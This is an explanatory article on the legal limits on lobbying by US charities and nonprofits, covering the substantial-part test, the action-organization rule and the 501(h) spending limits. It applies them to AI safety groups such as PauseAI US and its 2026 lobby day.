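# Legal limits on lobbying by AI safety charities and nonprofits in the United States, United Kingdom and European Union

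## Why the law limits lobbying by charities

AI safety organizations work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many are charities or other nonprofits, and many want new laws. One way to press for a law is to hold a lobby day, when volunteers meet lawmakers or their staff in person to ask for a policy. PauseAI US, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt development of the most capable AI systems, held one in Washington in April 2026 as part of a four-day conference.

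The preliminary agenda in PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* ran from Saturday, April 11 to Tuesday, April 14. Volunteers would fly in on Saturday and spend all of Sunday in training, workshops and preparation for their meetings. On Monday they would visit the offices of their own representatives and senators on Capitol Hill, then join an afternoon protest outside the Capitol, for which, according to PauseAI, the Capitol Police gave a permit. Tuesday was for meetings that would not fit into Monday. Felix De Simone, the group's organizing director, later said that close to 100 people joined the protest. De Simone also wrote in *A future worth fighting for* that dozens of volunteers from 18 states took part in the congressional meetings.

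According to one participant's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, De Simone had arranged those meetings for at least sixty people, and the organizers supplied talking points. Volunteers were to ask first for a global treaty halting frontier AI development and for public statements about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced in September 2025. The participant wrote that PauseAI US thought the bill good enough to endorse "with their limited lobbying budget".

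In the United States, tax law can limit how much an organization spends on asking lawmakers to change policy, even if the organization exists to change policy. Whether the limit applies depends on the organization's legal form.

### Three kinds of rule

Charity and tax law limits how much an organization may lobby while keeping its charitable status. Registration law requires disclosure of who lobbies, for whom and at what cost, and election law covers support for candidates. These laws apply separately, so a charity that lobbies within its limit may still have to register, and registering does not allow it to exceed that limit. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a survey for the US Congress's research service, notes that the tax code does not replace the lobbying and election statutes.

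In England and Wales, the limits depend mainly on a charity's purpose. A charity may campaign for a change in the law to support its purpose, but changing the law cannot itself be that purpose. The European Union relies mainly on disclosure through the Transparency Register, a public database of organizations that seek to influence EU institutions.

The strictest election rule for American charities is in the tax code. An organization exempt under section 501(c)(3), the section for charities, may not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. The law permits some lobbying but no campaigning. A charity that campaigns can lose its exempt status, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can also tax the money spent at 10 percent, and at a further 100 percent if the charity does not correct the violation in time. Congress added the ban, known as the Johnson Amendment,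 in 1954 through a floor amendment by Senator Lyndon Johnson. Johnson compared it to the existing lobbying rule, but Chung points out that he misdescribed that rule as denying exemption to every organization that lobbied.

On a lobby day, a charity may send volunteers to ask a senator to back a bill, but it may not have them offer help with the senator's re-election. The boundary is less clear for public statements. The IRS looks at whether a message identifies a candidate, approves or disapproves of the candidate's positions, mentions voting, or comes out close to an election, and it makes some allowance for messages timed to a scheduled vote on legislation. A speech in April that criticizes Congress as a whole is probably safe, but a leaflet in October attacking one senator's record on AI would need a lawyer's review.

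The ban is being challenged in court, but on grounds that would probably not help a secular charity. National Religious Broadcasters, two Texas churches and another religious group sued in 2024 to exempt religious organizations from it, and in July 2025 the IRS agreed to a settlement that would have let the two churches speak freely about candidates. A federal judge in Tyler, Texas, dismissed the suit on March 31, 2026 (Texas Tribune, 2026), holding that the court had no authority to approve the settlement (Bloomberg Government, *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling*, 2026). Both sides appealed. As of October 1, the Fifth Circuit had not ruled, and the Justice Department had filed a brief supporting the churches (Brumley, *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court*, 2026). The brief relies on a doctrine that an AI safety group could not invoke, church autonomy,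 under which civil courts stay out of church matters.

### Legal forms and what a deduction is worth

Roughly thirty types of organization can be tax-exempt under section 501(c). AI safety groups mostly have to choose between 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4).

A 501(c)(3) charity generally pays no federal income tax, and its donors may deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Every 501(c)(3) is either a public charity or a private foundation. The IRS presumes that it is a private foundation until it shows that it qualifies as a public charity, either through broad public support or on other grounds. Private foundations usually have one donor or a few. A public charity may lobby up to a limit, whereas a private foundation must generally pay tax on whatever it spends on lobbying.

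A 501(c)(4) organization, which the tax code describes as a civic league or an organization for social welfare, is also exempt from income tax. It may lobby without limit to further its purpose, and it may do some campaign work for candidates as long as that is not its primary activity. However, its donors get no charitable deduction.

The extra cost of giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a public charity depends on the donor. Suppose a donor can deduct a gift in full and pays tax at 30 percent on the last dollar of income. A $1,000 gift to a public charity lowers this donor's tax bill by $300, so it really costs $700. A 501(c)(4) would receive only $700 at the same cost to the donor, which makes each dollar it receives about 43 percent more expensive to give. A donor who does not claim deductions loses nothing by choosing the 501(c)(4), so the difference matters most to groups that rely on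 large gifts from people with high tax rates.

The law also distinguishes direct lobbying, which means telling lawmakers or their staff one's view on specific legislation, from grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact lawmakers about specific legislation. These definitions apply to charities that choose to have their lobbying measured in dollars; the default rule is looser. AI safety groups use the term "grassroots lobbying" more freely. PauseAI US used it to describe its April conference, but a volunteer who sits in a Senate office and asks for a vote on the AI Risk Evaluation Act on the group's behalf is doing something much closer to direct lobbying in the legal sense. The distinction matters because charities measured in dollars have a tighter cap on grassroots lobbying.

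### Where the US limit came from

The limit is older than the modern tax code, and Congress did little to explain it. In 1919 the Treasury held that organizations formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda" were not educational, so gifts to them were not deductible. Donors and organizations went to court, with mixed results. Some judges refused the deduction to any group that advocated change, while others considered how controversial the advocacy was or whether the group meant to influence legislation. In *Slee v. Commissioner* (1930), usually treated as the leading case, a federal appeals court denied the deduction because the recipient did not appear to confine its lobbying to causes that served its charitable purpose.

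Four years later Congress wrote its own rule, whose passage Manny (2012) traced in *Nonprofit Legislative Speech*. On March 21, 1934 Pat Harrison, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, moved to end the deduction for gifts to organizations that carried on propaganda, tried to influence legislation or took part in partisan politics. The committee agreed without debate or a recorded vote. Read literally, the motion would have applied to organizations that did any lobbying. By April 2 the text was changed to say that "no substantial part" of an organization's activities may be an attempt to influence legislation, a limit that still applies to most American charities. Manny found no record of why. Congress removed the clause on partisan politics before enactment, apparently because legislators thought it too broad, and added a different version in 1954.

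The little debate that took place was about selfish lobbying. One senator, David Reed, objected to donors deducting gifts that paid for lobbying in their own interest, but worried that the wording would also catch groups with no selfish motive. Others answered that nobody could reliably tell the two apart, so gifts to any organization that lobbied should lose the deduction. The resulting statute does not distinguish between them. It limits how much a charity lobbies, whereas the judges in *Slee* had asked whether the lobbying served the charity's purpose. Most people would grant that an AI safety charity's aim is sincere and public-spirited, but that does not entitle it to lobby more.

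Congress never said how much lobbying is substantial. In 1976 it added section 501(h), which lets public charities other than churches choose to have their lobbying measured by spending against fixed dollar limits, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. The 1934 wording still applies to every charity that does not make this choice.

### The subsidy argument and the challenge to it

The First Amendment protects speech, including lobbying, and the right to petition the government. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), however, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that taking a tax benefit away from groups that lobby too much penalizes them for speaking.

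Taxation With Representation of Washington was a nonprofit that worked on federal tax policy. Its founders created it to replace two older organizations, a 501(c)(3) that published a journal and brought lawsuits, and a 501(c)(4) that lobbied. The new group sought 501(c)(3) status for all of this work, which would have let tax-deductible donations fund its lobbying. The IRS refused because lobbying would be a substantial part of the group's work, and the group sued.

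Its free-speech argument relied on *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). California had offered a property tax exemption only to people who signed a declaration that they did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government, and the Court had held that denying people an exemption because of their speech amounts to punishing them for it. The justices in *Regan* accepted that principle but did not think TWR's case was comparable. They reasoned that exemptions and deductions work much like cash grants from the Treasury, because when a donor deducts a gift, other taxpayers cover part of it. A group that cannot use deductible gifts to lobby is still free to lobby with other money. "Congress has simply chosen not to pay for TWR's lobbying," Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the Court. An earlier case, *Cammarano v. United States* (1959), had upheld a rule that businesses could not deduct the cost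 of lobbying.

The group also complained of unequal treatment, because veterans' organizations could receive deductible gifts and lobby as much as they liked. The Court replied that Congress may choose whom to subsidize if it has a rational reason, such as rewarding past military service. It added that the case would be different if Congress had meant to suppress particular ideas. On its face, the limit doesn't do that, since it treats a charity that wants AI development paused the same as one that wants it sped up.

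The subsidy argument is persuasive about the lobbying money. It is weaker about everything else a charity does, and Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by two colleagues, wrote separately to say so. A charity that lobbies too much does not merely lose the deduction on the gifts that paid for the lobbying. It loses its charitable status altogether, and with it the deduction on gifts for research, teaching and all its other work. Blackmun thought that this, taken alone, would be unconstitutional. (He compared it to a tax rule that refused a business all its deductions because it had lobbied, which he took to be plainly a penalty.)

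Blackmun thought the limit was constitutional only because section 501(c)(4) lets a charity lobby through a separate affiliate and keep deductible gifts for the rest of its work. The majority also relied on this option, and noted that the IRS apparently required only separate incorporation and records showing that no deductible money paid for the lobbying. Blackmun added that if the IRS ever tried to stop charities from controlling what their affiliates say, the First Amendment problems would be "insurmountable".

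So the constitutional case for the limit depends on whether a charity can realistically set up the second organization. A large charity plainly can. A group with three employees has the same right, but it must pay for another set of accounts and find donors who will give without a tax deduction. The Court called the requirements "not unduly burdensome", which seems a fair description of the paperwork, but it did not consider whether a small group could raise the money.

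The Court granted that charities might well serve the public better if they could lobby more, but it left that policy question to Congress. Manny argues that Congress has judged it badly. Many charity leaders wrongly believe that they may not lobby at all, and the vague term "substantial" and the severe penalty deter careful organizations from lawful lobbying. Manny would let public charities lobby without limit, while keeping the tax on private foundations. The best reply is still the 1934 argument that the deduction would then subsidize lobbying by donors with private interests as readily as by anyone else, and no one has found a good way to tell them apart. That argument supports having some limit, but it is a much weaker defense of a limit that nobody can state as a number.

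### Whom the rules bind

The rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union limit organizations that arrange and pay for lobbying. They do not stop individuals from meeting their own representatives. For example, a constituent can book an appointment with a senator's office and ask for a treaty on AI without counting against any charity's lobbying allowance.

The April event had both elements. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is by a participant who attended in a personal capacity and met the offices of New Jersey legislators as a constituent, which anyone may do. PauseAI US ran the workshop, and its organizing director booked the appointments and prepared the binders. If the organizer of such a day is a 501(c)(3) charity, the staff time and money it spends on that work may count as the charity's lobbying.

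## The default US rule: no substantial part, and no aim that only a law can achieve

Under the substantial-part test, whose wording dates from 1934, no substantial part of a public charity's activities may be an attempt to influence legislation. The test still applies to any public charity that has not chosen the fixed dollar limits of section 501(h). In 2012, Manny cited an estimate that the test covered more than 90 percent of public charities, and other figures suggesting that fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had chosen the dollar limits.

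Treasury regulations call a group an "action organization" if it is too devoted to legislation or elections to be a 501(c)(3) charity. A charity becomes one if it lobbies too much, or if it campaigns for a main goal that only a law can achieve, however little the campaign costs. The second rule is much less well known, but it matters a good deal to groups that want a law or treaty to stop AI development.

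### How much lobbying is substantial

The governing regulation, the IRS's *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2019), defines lobbying broadly. A charity attempts to influence legislation when it contacts lawmakers, or urges the public to contact them, to propose, support or oppose a law, or when it simply advocates the adoption or rejection of a law. Legislation means action by Congress, a state legislature or a local council, or by voters in a referendum. *Lobbying Issues*, an IRS staff text by Kindell and Reilly from about 1996, adds foreign laws and Senate votes on nominees, because the test is whether a legislative body votes on the item. A request to a government agency generally does not count as lobbying, unless the charity is asking the agency to support or oppose a bill.

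None of this sets a numerical threshold for "substantial". Charities most often hear the figure of 5 percent, which comes from *Seasongood v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1955), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit about a tiny civic group in Cincinnati. Murray Seasongood and his wife had deducted their gifts to the group, the Hamilton County Good Government League. The League ran a radio forum, distributed leaflets on controlling rats and urged people to vote. It also endorsed candidates, which the law did not yet forbid, and supported or opposed legislation. The Tax Court thought this political work substantial and refused the deductions.

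The appeals court reversed, relying largely on Seasongood's testimony that the political work took up somewhat less than 5 percent of the League's time and effort. The government did not successfully challenge that figure. The judges decided that less than 5 percent was not substantial in this case, but they did not decide what larger share would be. Kindell and Reilly considered the decision "of limited help", partly because it is not clear how the court reached the 5 percent figure and partly because later courts took a wider view of which activities count as lobbying. They added that people often use 5 percent as a rule of thumb anyway.

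The higher figure comes from *Haswell v. United States* (1974), decided by the Court of Claims. Anthony Haswell founded the National Association of Railroad Passengers to preserve passenger trains. Quimbee's *Haswell v. United States*, a summary for law students, reports that the association hired a well-connected Washington lobbying firm soon after its founding and gave congressional committees testimony and written material that took a side. Kindell and Reilly report that lobbying made up between 16.6 and 20.5 percent of the association's spending over the four years in dispute. The court found this lobbying substantial. It called the percentages a strong indication but said that a percentage alone could not decide the matter.

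Charities sometimes treat these two cases as the ends of one scale, on which lobbying is safe below 5 percent, dangerous above 16 percent and doubtful in between. That is a reasonable rough guide, but Seasongood's figure was a share of time and effort, while the figures in *Haswell* were shares of spending. The League's lobbying cost it almost nothing, so its share of spending would have been close to zero.

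Another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, refused to use percentages in *Christian Echoes National Ministry, Inc. v. United States of America* (1972). The case concerned an Oklahoma ministry that fought communism and liberalism through broadcasts, magazines and rallies, and took in roughly $677,000 to $1 million a year in the early and mid-1960s. Its president, Billy James Hargis, testified that he had never lobbied in Washington or taken sides on a bill. The trial judge accepted this, apart from the ministry's support for an amendment to restore prayer in public schools, and upheld the ministry's tax exemption.

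The appeals court thought that far too narrow. It listed 22 appeals in the ministry's publications, including calls to abolish the federal income tax, leave the United Nations and write to Congress about free speech. It also cited attempts to shape opinion on subjects such as gun control, the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty. The court held that all of these were attempts to influence legislation, even where the ministry named no bill. It said that a percentage test "obscures the complexity" of weighing a group's activities against its objectives and circumstances, and it found the ministry's lobbying "substantial and continuous". The ministry had also attacked and supported candidates, which was a separate reason to deny the exemption, so the case is poor evidence of how much lobbying alone would have been too much.

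The decision is more useful on what counts as lobbying. An AI safety charity that runs a newsletter calling for a global treaty on AI is probably lobbying under this test, even though no treaty text exists and the newsletter never mentions a senator. The dollar limits use narrower definitions, which would exclude much of that material.

The IRS has not set a percentage threshold of its own, and Manny describes the resulting method as a "smell test". In a 1975 memorandum that Kindell and Reilly quote, IRS lawyers advised against any percentage test based on spending and said 10 percent would be "unjustifiably high" even as a trigger for a closer audit. This internal advice does not bind a court, but it is relevant to a charity that spends 12 percent of its budget on lobbying and relies on that being below the percentage in *Haswell*.

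### Why volunteers' hours count

The statute limits a charity's activities, including those that cost nothing. In *Seasongood*, the political work was largely, perhaps entirely, personal effort by members. The League hired nobody for it and did not need to spend its funds on it. The judges still asked whether the work was substantial, and measured it by time. The 1975 memorandum also listed volunteer time as evidence of an activity's importance to a charity, along with the activity's share of the budget, the publicity the charity gives it, and whether the charity pursues it continuously or only occasionally.

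This is awkward for lobby days, which cost little because volunteers do most of the work. Suppose a charity has three full-time employees who together work 6,000 hours a year. It brings sixty volunteers to Washington, and each spends eight hours in training and eight in meetings, for a total of 960 hours. The staff spend 200 hours on arrangements. Lobbying then takes up a little over 3 percent of staff time, which is most of what the charity pays for, but about 17 percent of all hours worked (1,160 of 6,960) when volunteers are included.

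The same event is therefore comfortably below the usual rule of thumb on one measure and more than three times above it on the other. No authority has settled which measure a court should use. As Manny points out, the test is not even consistent about what a charity's lobbying should be measured against. A charity is in a better position if its volunteers also do a lot of other work. In this example, another 3,000 volunteer hours spent on reading groups and technical workshops that did not promote legislation would lower the share to about 12 percent. Holding the lobby day only once a year would also help, but publicizing it heavily would not.

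The training hours belong in the count. In a 1960 case that Kindell and Reilly also discuss, the Court of Claims included the time that members of the League of Women Voters spent studying public issues, discussing them and agreeing on positions before they approached any lawmaker. A Sunday workshop on how to ask a senator's office for a treaty is much closer to lobbying than those activities are.

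A charity might answer that the volunteers were acting for themselves, as constituents. To address this, IRS lawyers have applied the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts count as another's. An act belongs to the organization if an official does it with actual or apparent authority, if an agent does it within the scope of the job, or if the organization later approves it. A 1984 memorandum by IRS lawyers attributed members' work on election campaigns to a charity because its publication had announced that it would send members, the members had said that they represented it, it had paid some of their costs, and its officials had known and had not tried to stop them.

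Most organized lobby days would look similar. The organizer advertises the event, books the meetings and supplies the talking points, and volunteers often introduce themselves with its name. But if a volunteer learns about AI policy from a charity and later makes a private appointment with a representative, the charity has a good argument that those hours should not count as its own. A charity can also avoid most of the problem by choosing the dollar limits. In the IRS's *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990), the official explanation of the rules for that choice, the Treasury wrote that the rules do not restrict lobbying that requires no spending, such as some lobbying by genuine, unreimbursed volunteers.

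### What a charity risks

A charity that fails the substantial-part test in a single year can lose its exemption, and its donors can lose their deductions. Charities subject to the dollar limits are better protected, because they lose their status only if their lobbying far exceeds those limits over a four-year period. However, the best-known cases involved long campaigns. The lobbying in *Haswell* covered four years, and in another case the Tenth Circuit looked at publications from 1961 to 1968.

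Congress added two taxes in section 4912 of the tax code in 1987, after hearings about the National Endowment for the Preservation of Liberty. This charity had reportedly received money from the Iran-Contra arms sales and had campaigned for aid to the Nicaraguan Contras. Kindell and Reilly explain that a House committee worried that such a group could spend all its deductible gifts on lobbying and close before an audit, so that losing its exemption would have no effect. A charity that loses its status for excessive lobbying now owes 5 percent of what it spent on lobbying that year. Managers owe another 5 percent if they willfully and without good reason agreed to the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its status as a result.

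Neither tax has a cap, but the rate is low. A charity that had spent $100,000 on lobbying would owe $5,000, and managers who knowingly approved the spending would owe a further $5,000. The taxes apply only to money spent, so volunteers' hours can contribute to a charity losing its exemption but do not increase the tax. Churches, private foundations and charities under the dollar limits do not pay these taxes.

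Section 504, which dates from 1976, is harsher. With some exceptions, it permanently bars a charity that loses its status for lobbying too much from becoming a 501(c)(4) organization. A group that chooses the 501(c)(4) form from the start can lobby as much as it likes, because the IRS regulation allows a group that is an action organization because of its lobbying to qualify if it meets the ordinary requirements.

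Being refused charity status at the start has much milder consequences than losing it later, because section 504 applies only to organizations that have been charities. In *Determination Letter 201908024* (2019), the IRS refused charity status to an association that promoted a universal emergency telephone number. The cause was uncontroversial, but too much of the association's work was lobbying. The association was already tax-exempt as a business league.

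### An aim that only a law can achieve

A charity can stay well below 5 percent and still be an action organization. Under paragraph (c)(3)(iv) of the IRS regulation, this happens when a group meets two conditions. Its main or primary objective "may be attained only by legislation or a defeat of proposed legislation", and it "advocates, or campaigns for, the attainment" of that objective instead of confining itself to nonpartisan research and publishing the results. The IRS considers all the circumstances, including the group's founding documents and everything it does. There is no minimum amount of time or money. (The English rule on charities' purposes is similar.)

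The standard example is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 62-71* (1962), a published ruling about a group that promoted the "single tax", the idea, associated with Henry George, of taxing land instead of other things. The group looked educational. It studied how property taxes affected land values, ran discussion groups, sold books and pamphlets at nominal prices, and supplied lecturers to schools and civic clubs. If it closed, its remaining assets would go to a charitable or educational use.

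However, its trustees and voting members all had to be avowed supporters of the theory, and its stated policy was to promote the theory through political action as well as education. The IRS accepted that the research might be educational on its own. But it refused the exemption because only a legislature can introduce a tax, the group existed mainly to promote this one, and it encouraged people to take political action to get it. The ruling did not depend on how much the group lobbied and contains no estimate of that.

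Kindell and Reilly compare it with two later rulings that favored the organizations. In 1964 the IRS let a legal education charity keep its status after it hired experts to study a proposed amendment to reform a state's courts. Only voters could adopt the amendment, but the charity published its analysis without taking a side. In 1970 the IRS approved a group that drew up regional policies for local governments. Some of the plans needed legislation, but the group did not recommend any or approach lawmakers about it. A research institute can therefore study how a treaty to halt AI development might work, even if only governments could adopt one. It risks its charitable status if the treaty is its main goal and it campaigns for it.

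### Whether the 501(h) election removes this rule

According to the regulations, a charity that elects to be judged by the dollar limits must still meet the test of its primary objective. The rule, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, provides that a charity under those limits may "nevertheless lose its tax exempt status" if it is an action organization because of election campaigning or its primary objective. The general regulation on charities is consistent with this, since it protects a charity that has made the election only from the paragraph on substantial lobbying.

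A staff text by Kindell and Reilly seems to contradict this. They wrote that lobbying may lead to revocation for these charities only if spending goes too far above the limits over four years, and that the IRS should therefore not use the action-organization tests to decide whether they have lobbied substantially. Taken literally, the first claim leaves no room for the rule about objectives. But the second concerns only the amount of lobbying, on which everyone agrees, and a staff text could not override a regulation in any case.

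A better argument relies on the purpose of the 1976 law. Congress offered the dollar limits because charities could not tell how much lobbying was allowed, and a congressional explanation at the time described the limits as a replacement for uncertain standards. Charities gain little certainty if they can stay within the limit and still lose their exemption over how the IRS describes their main goal. A court might find that persuasive. However, the election is an exception to the ban on substantial lobbying, while the rule about objectives rests on a separate requirement that a charity operate exclusively for charitable or educational purposes. The regulation is clear enough that a charity should plan on the rule applying.

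### Applying the rule to a halt on frontier AI

Suppose a charity's main goal is to halt development of the most capable AI systems, and it holds a yearly lobby day to ask Congress for a treaty. It clearly campaigns for its goal, so its charitable status depends on whether that goal can be reached "only by legislation".

Read literally, that wording favors the charity. The companies that build these systems could stop, either by agreement with one another or under pressure from employees, customers and investors. A government agency might also restrict them under powers it already has, which would not be legislation. By contrast, no group of private landowners could have brought in the single tax by themselves. A charity that spends much of its time trying to persuade AI companies to stop would have evidence that it takes routes other than legislation seriously.

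The IRS could reply that these routes exist only in theory. One company that stops may fall behind its competitors, and a halt in one country would not bind companies elsewhere. Many people who want a halt make this argument to explain why a law or treaty is necessary. If a charity's website says that companies will never stop voluntarily, the IRS can use that as evidence that the charity's aim requires a law, because it may consider everything the group publishes.

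A treaty is a riskier goal than a halt. Under US law, a treaty needs the Senate's consent, and the Tenth Circuit counted appeals about treaties as attempts to influence legislation. A president can make some international agreements without a Senate vote, so legislation may not strictly be the only way to achieve this goal. But the first request PauseAI US gave its volunteers in April 2026 was for a global treaty, and a charity that built its whole program around such a request would have trouble presenting legislation as just one possible means.

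Much depends on how broadly the charity's objective is described. If its main goal is to reduce the danger from AI, technical research, public education and better practices at companies all serve that goal, and legislation is one method among several. Judge Learned Hand made a similar point in *Slee*, saying that a society to prevent cruelty to children or animals needs the support of the law to achieve its ends, and that it does not stop being a charity when it asks for that support. But almost any campaign has a broader aim. The single-tax group could have said that it wanted a fairer economy, yet the IRS judged it by the specific doctrine that it taught and that its leaders had to believe.

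Calling the purpose educational does not help much. Under the IRS regulation, an educational organization may take a position if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for people to reach their own conclusions. A charity may also try to win the public over to its views on controversial questions, but only if it is not an action organization, so it cannot use this permission to escape the rule. The single-tax group described its work as education and lost. In 1952, a federal appeals court discounted another group's informational material about unequal taxes on businesses because the group's ultimate aim was to change the tax laws.

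A group's activities are likely to carry more weight than the wording of its charter. A charity that teaches the public about AI risk, publishes arguments on both sides, presses companies directly and holds one lobby day a year has a good case that its main objective does not require legislation. A group has a weak case if it exists to pass one bill or obtain one treaty and its lectures and leaflets all end with a request to write to Congress. Many groups that want a halt fall between these, and the outcome for them is hard to predict. The 1962 ruling does not settle whether "only" means that no other route is conceivable or that no other route is realistic, and the distinction made no difference for the goal in that case.

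## The 501(h) election and its spending limits

Under section 501(h), a public charity can replace the vague substantial-part test with a dollar limit on its lobbying. Volunteers' unpaid hours do not count toward that limit.

The Treasury regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the example of a charity that spends exactly its limit on lobbying every year, while "numerous unpaid volunteers" also do a substantial amount of lobbying on its behalf. It owes no tax and keeps its exemption. The charity holding the imaginary lobby day with sixty volunteers would count only the cost of its 200 staff hours and its other lobbying expenses for the day.

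### Making the election

Nearly every public charity may make the 501(h) election, but churches, some church-related bodies and private foundations may not. *Lobbying Activities of Tax-exempt Nonprofit Organizations*, a legal article, also lists as ineligible any group whose objectives can be achieved only through legislation.

A charity makes the election by filing Form 5768 with the IRS. *Worry-Free Lobbying For Nonprofits* (2015), a guide for charities, describes a one-page form that asks for the charity's name and address, the first tax year the election should cover and an officer's signature. The charity can file at any time during a tax year, and the election covers that whole year, including the months before it filed. A charity whose tax year is the calendar year could therefore file in December and have the dollar limits apply to its spending on a lobby day in April. The election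 then continues until the charity revokes it, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*.

Revoking the election takes longer than making it. A revocation takes effect only in the following tax year, so a charity that has overspent cannot escape the consequences by revoking in December. Federal regulations also bar a new election for the first year of a revocation, so a charity that revokes in 2026 is subject to the substantial-part test for all of 2027.

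### The formula

The limit depends on a charity's exempt purpose expenditures, which are broadly what it spends in a year on its charitable purposes. The rates work like income tax brackets, except that they fall as spending rises.

| Exempt purpose expenditures | Lobbying limit for the year |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of the total |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
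| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

A charity may spend at most a quarter of its limit on grassroots lobbying. Direct lobbying has no separate ceiling, so a charity that does no grassroots lobbying can spend the full amount on meetings with lawmakers.

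Under section 4911 of the tax code, the spending base used to calculate the lobbying limit includes program spending, administrative costs incurred for charitable purposes, and the lobbying itself. For a small charity, each additional dollar of lobbying therefore raises the limit by 20 cents. Buildings and equipment count only through annual straight-line depreciation. The base excludes payments to outside fundraisers and the costs of a separate fundraising unit. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* also lists investment management and unrelated businesses as exclusions.

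Nobody seems to have written down why Congress chose these numbers. Manny traced the nine bills that preceded the law over six years and found hints about why the rates fall, but no reason for the particular amounts. Parts of the law can still be traced to earlier proposals. In 1969 Senator John Sherman Cooper proposed allowing charities unlimited direct lobbying but no grassroots lobbying. A House bill of 1972 would have let charities spend 20 percent of their budgets on lobbying, with no more than 5 percent on grassroots work, the same one-to-four ratio as in the present law. The Treasury objected that this would permit at least $1.5 billion of grassroots lobbying and feared that charities would build up "slush funds". The sponsors answered in 1973 with rates that fell as budgets grew.

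### What the limits allow

Three hypothetical AI safety charities serve as examples: a small group that spends $300,000 a year, a national group that spends $1.2 million and a research institute that spends $20 million.

| Charity | Total lobbying limit | Grassroots ceiling within it | Limit as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, $300,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | 20% |
| National group, $1.2 million | $195,000 | $48,750 | 16.25% |
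| Research institute, $20 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5% |

The small group's lobbying limit is 20 percent of its exempt-purpose spending. The national group's limit is $195,000, made up of $175,000 for its first $1 million of spending and 10 percent of the remaining $200,000. The percentages alone would give the institute a limit of $1.15 million, but the cap reduces it to $1 million.

For the two smaller charities, these limits are far above the 5 percent that cautious charities treat as safe under the default test. The small group could spend $60,000 on direct lobbying without owing tax, but the court in *Haswell* found a similar share of spending substantial under the default test.

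### Going over the limit

Suppose the small group's total spending stays at $300,000, but it spends $80,000 a year on lobbying, including $20,000 on grassroots work. It is then $20,000 over its total lobbying limit and $5,000 over its grassroots limit. The law taxes only the larger excess, at 25 percent, so the group owes $5,000.

A charity can also owe the tax while staying below its total limit. If the same group spent $50,000 on lobbying, all of it grassroots, it would exceed the grassroots limit by $35,000 and owe $8,750.

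A charity that pays the tax keeps its exemption unless its lobbying over four years exceeds 150 percent of its combined limits for those years, or its grassroots lobbying exceeds 150 percent of its combined grassroots limits. The small group's four-year limits total $240,000, so it would lose its exemption if it spent more than $360,000 on lobbying or more than $90,000 on grassroots lobbying. It keeps its exemption because it spent $320,000, of which $80,000 was for grassroots lobbying.

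The group could do this every year indefinitely. In effect, it pays a surcharge of about 6 percent ($5,000 on $80,000) to spend more than a quarter of its budget on lobbying. It could spend up to $90,000 a year, or 30 percent of its budget, and pay a yearly tax of $7,500.

A charity loses its exemption automatically once it passes the 150 percent threshold, which can be harsh. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity spends $470,000 on lobbying over four years, well below its combined limits of $580,000. But $220,000 of this is grassroots lobbying, which is $2,500 more than 150 percent of its combined grassroots limits, so it loses its exemption. A charity that does a lot of public campaigning needs to track its grassroots spending at least as closely as its total.

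New charities have fewer years over which to average out a bad one. A charity isn't tested in its first year as a 501(c)(3), and later tests count only the years since it gained that status. In another of the regulation's examples, a new charity overspends for three years running, pays nearly $59,000 in tax and still loses its status because its lobbying totals $670,750, above the ceiling of $652,500. An older charity making its first election can pass the test in each of the first three years based on its election years alone, regardless of what it spent before.

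The charity loses its exemption for the tax year after the one in which it fails the test. The IRS's summary suggests that income from the four-year period also becomes taxable, but the regulation is the better authority. The charity can reapply for a later year if it shows that it would have met the test in its most recent full year and that it will not knowingly lobby too much again.

### Why affiliated charities share one limit

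Because the rates fall as a charity's spending rises, splitting a charity into smaller ones would raise the total amount it could spend on lobbying. A charity that spends $2 million a year may spend $250,000 of it on lobbying, while four charities that spend $500,000 each could together spend $400,000.

The tax code treats affiliated charities as a single organization if at least one has made the election. Two charities are affiliated if one's governing documents bind it to the other's decisions on legislative issues. They are also affiliated if one's directors, officers, senior paid staff or designated representatives hold enough votes on the other's board to cause or block action on those issues. Sharing a name or joining the same coalition is not enough. A national AI safety charity with separately incorporated state chapters would need to check both bylaws and boards for these ties. A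 chapter that must follow headquarters on which bills to support will probably share its spending limit.

The group adds up its members' spending and lobbying, and applies the formula and the four-year test to the totals. If the group fails the four-year test, every member that has made the election loses its tax-exempt status. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the members that have made the election share the yearly tax, generally in proportion to their lobbying if the group's total lobbying is over the limit. A member that has not made the election owes none of this tax, although its lobbying counts toward the group's total.

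A milder rule covers some federations whose governing documents bind members only on bills in Congress. The controlling organization adds its members' lobbying of Congress to its own, while members that control no other organization calculate their limits separately. All of these rules combine only 501(c)(3) charities, so lobbying by an affiliated 501(c)(4) organization does not count toward the charity's limit.

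### A cap from 1976

Congress did not index any of the dollar amounts to inflation. Consumer prices have risen more than fivefold since 1976, so the $1 million cap is now worth less than $200,000 in 1976 dollars. *The Retreat of Influence* (Faulk, Kim and MacIndoe, 2023) multiplies 1993 dollars by about 2.1 to convert them into 2023 dollars, which implies that the cap lost more than half its value in those thirty years.

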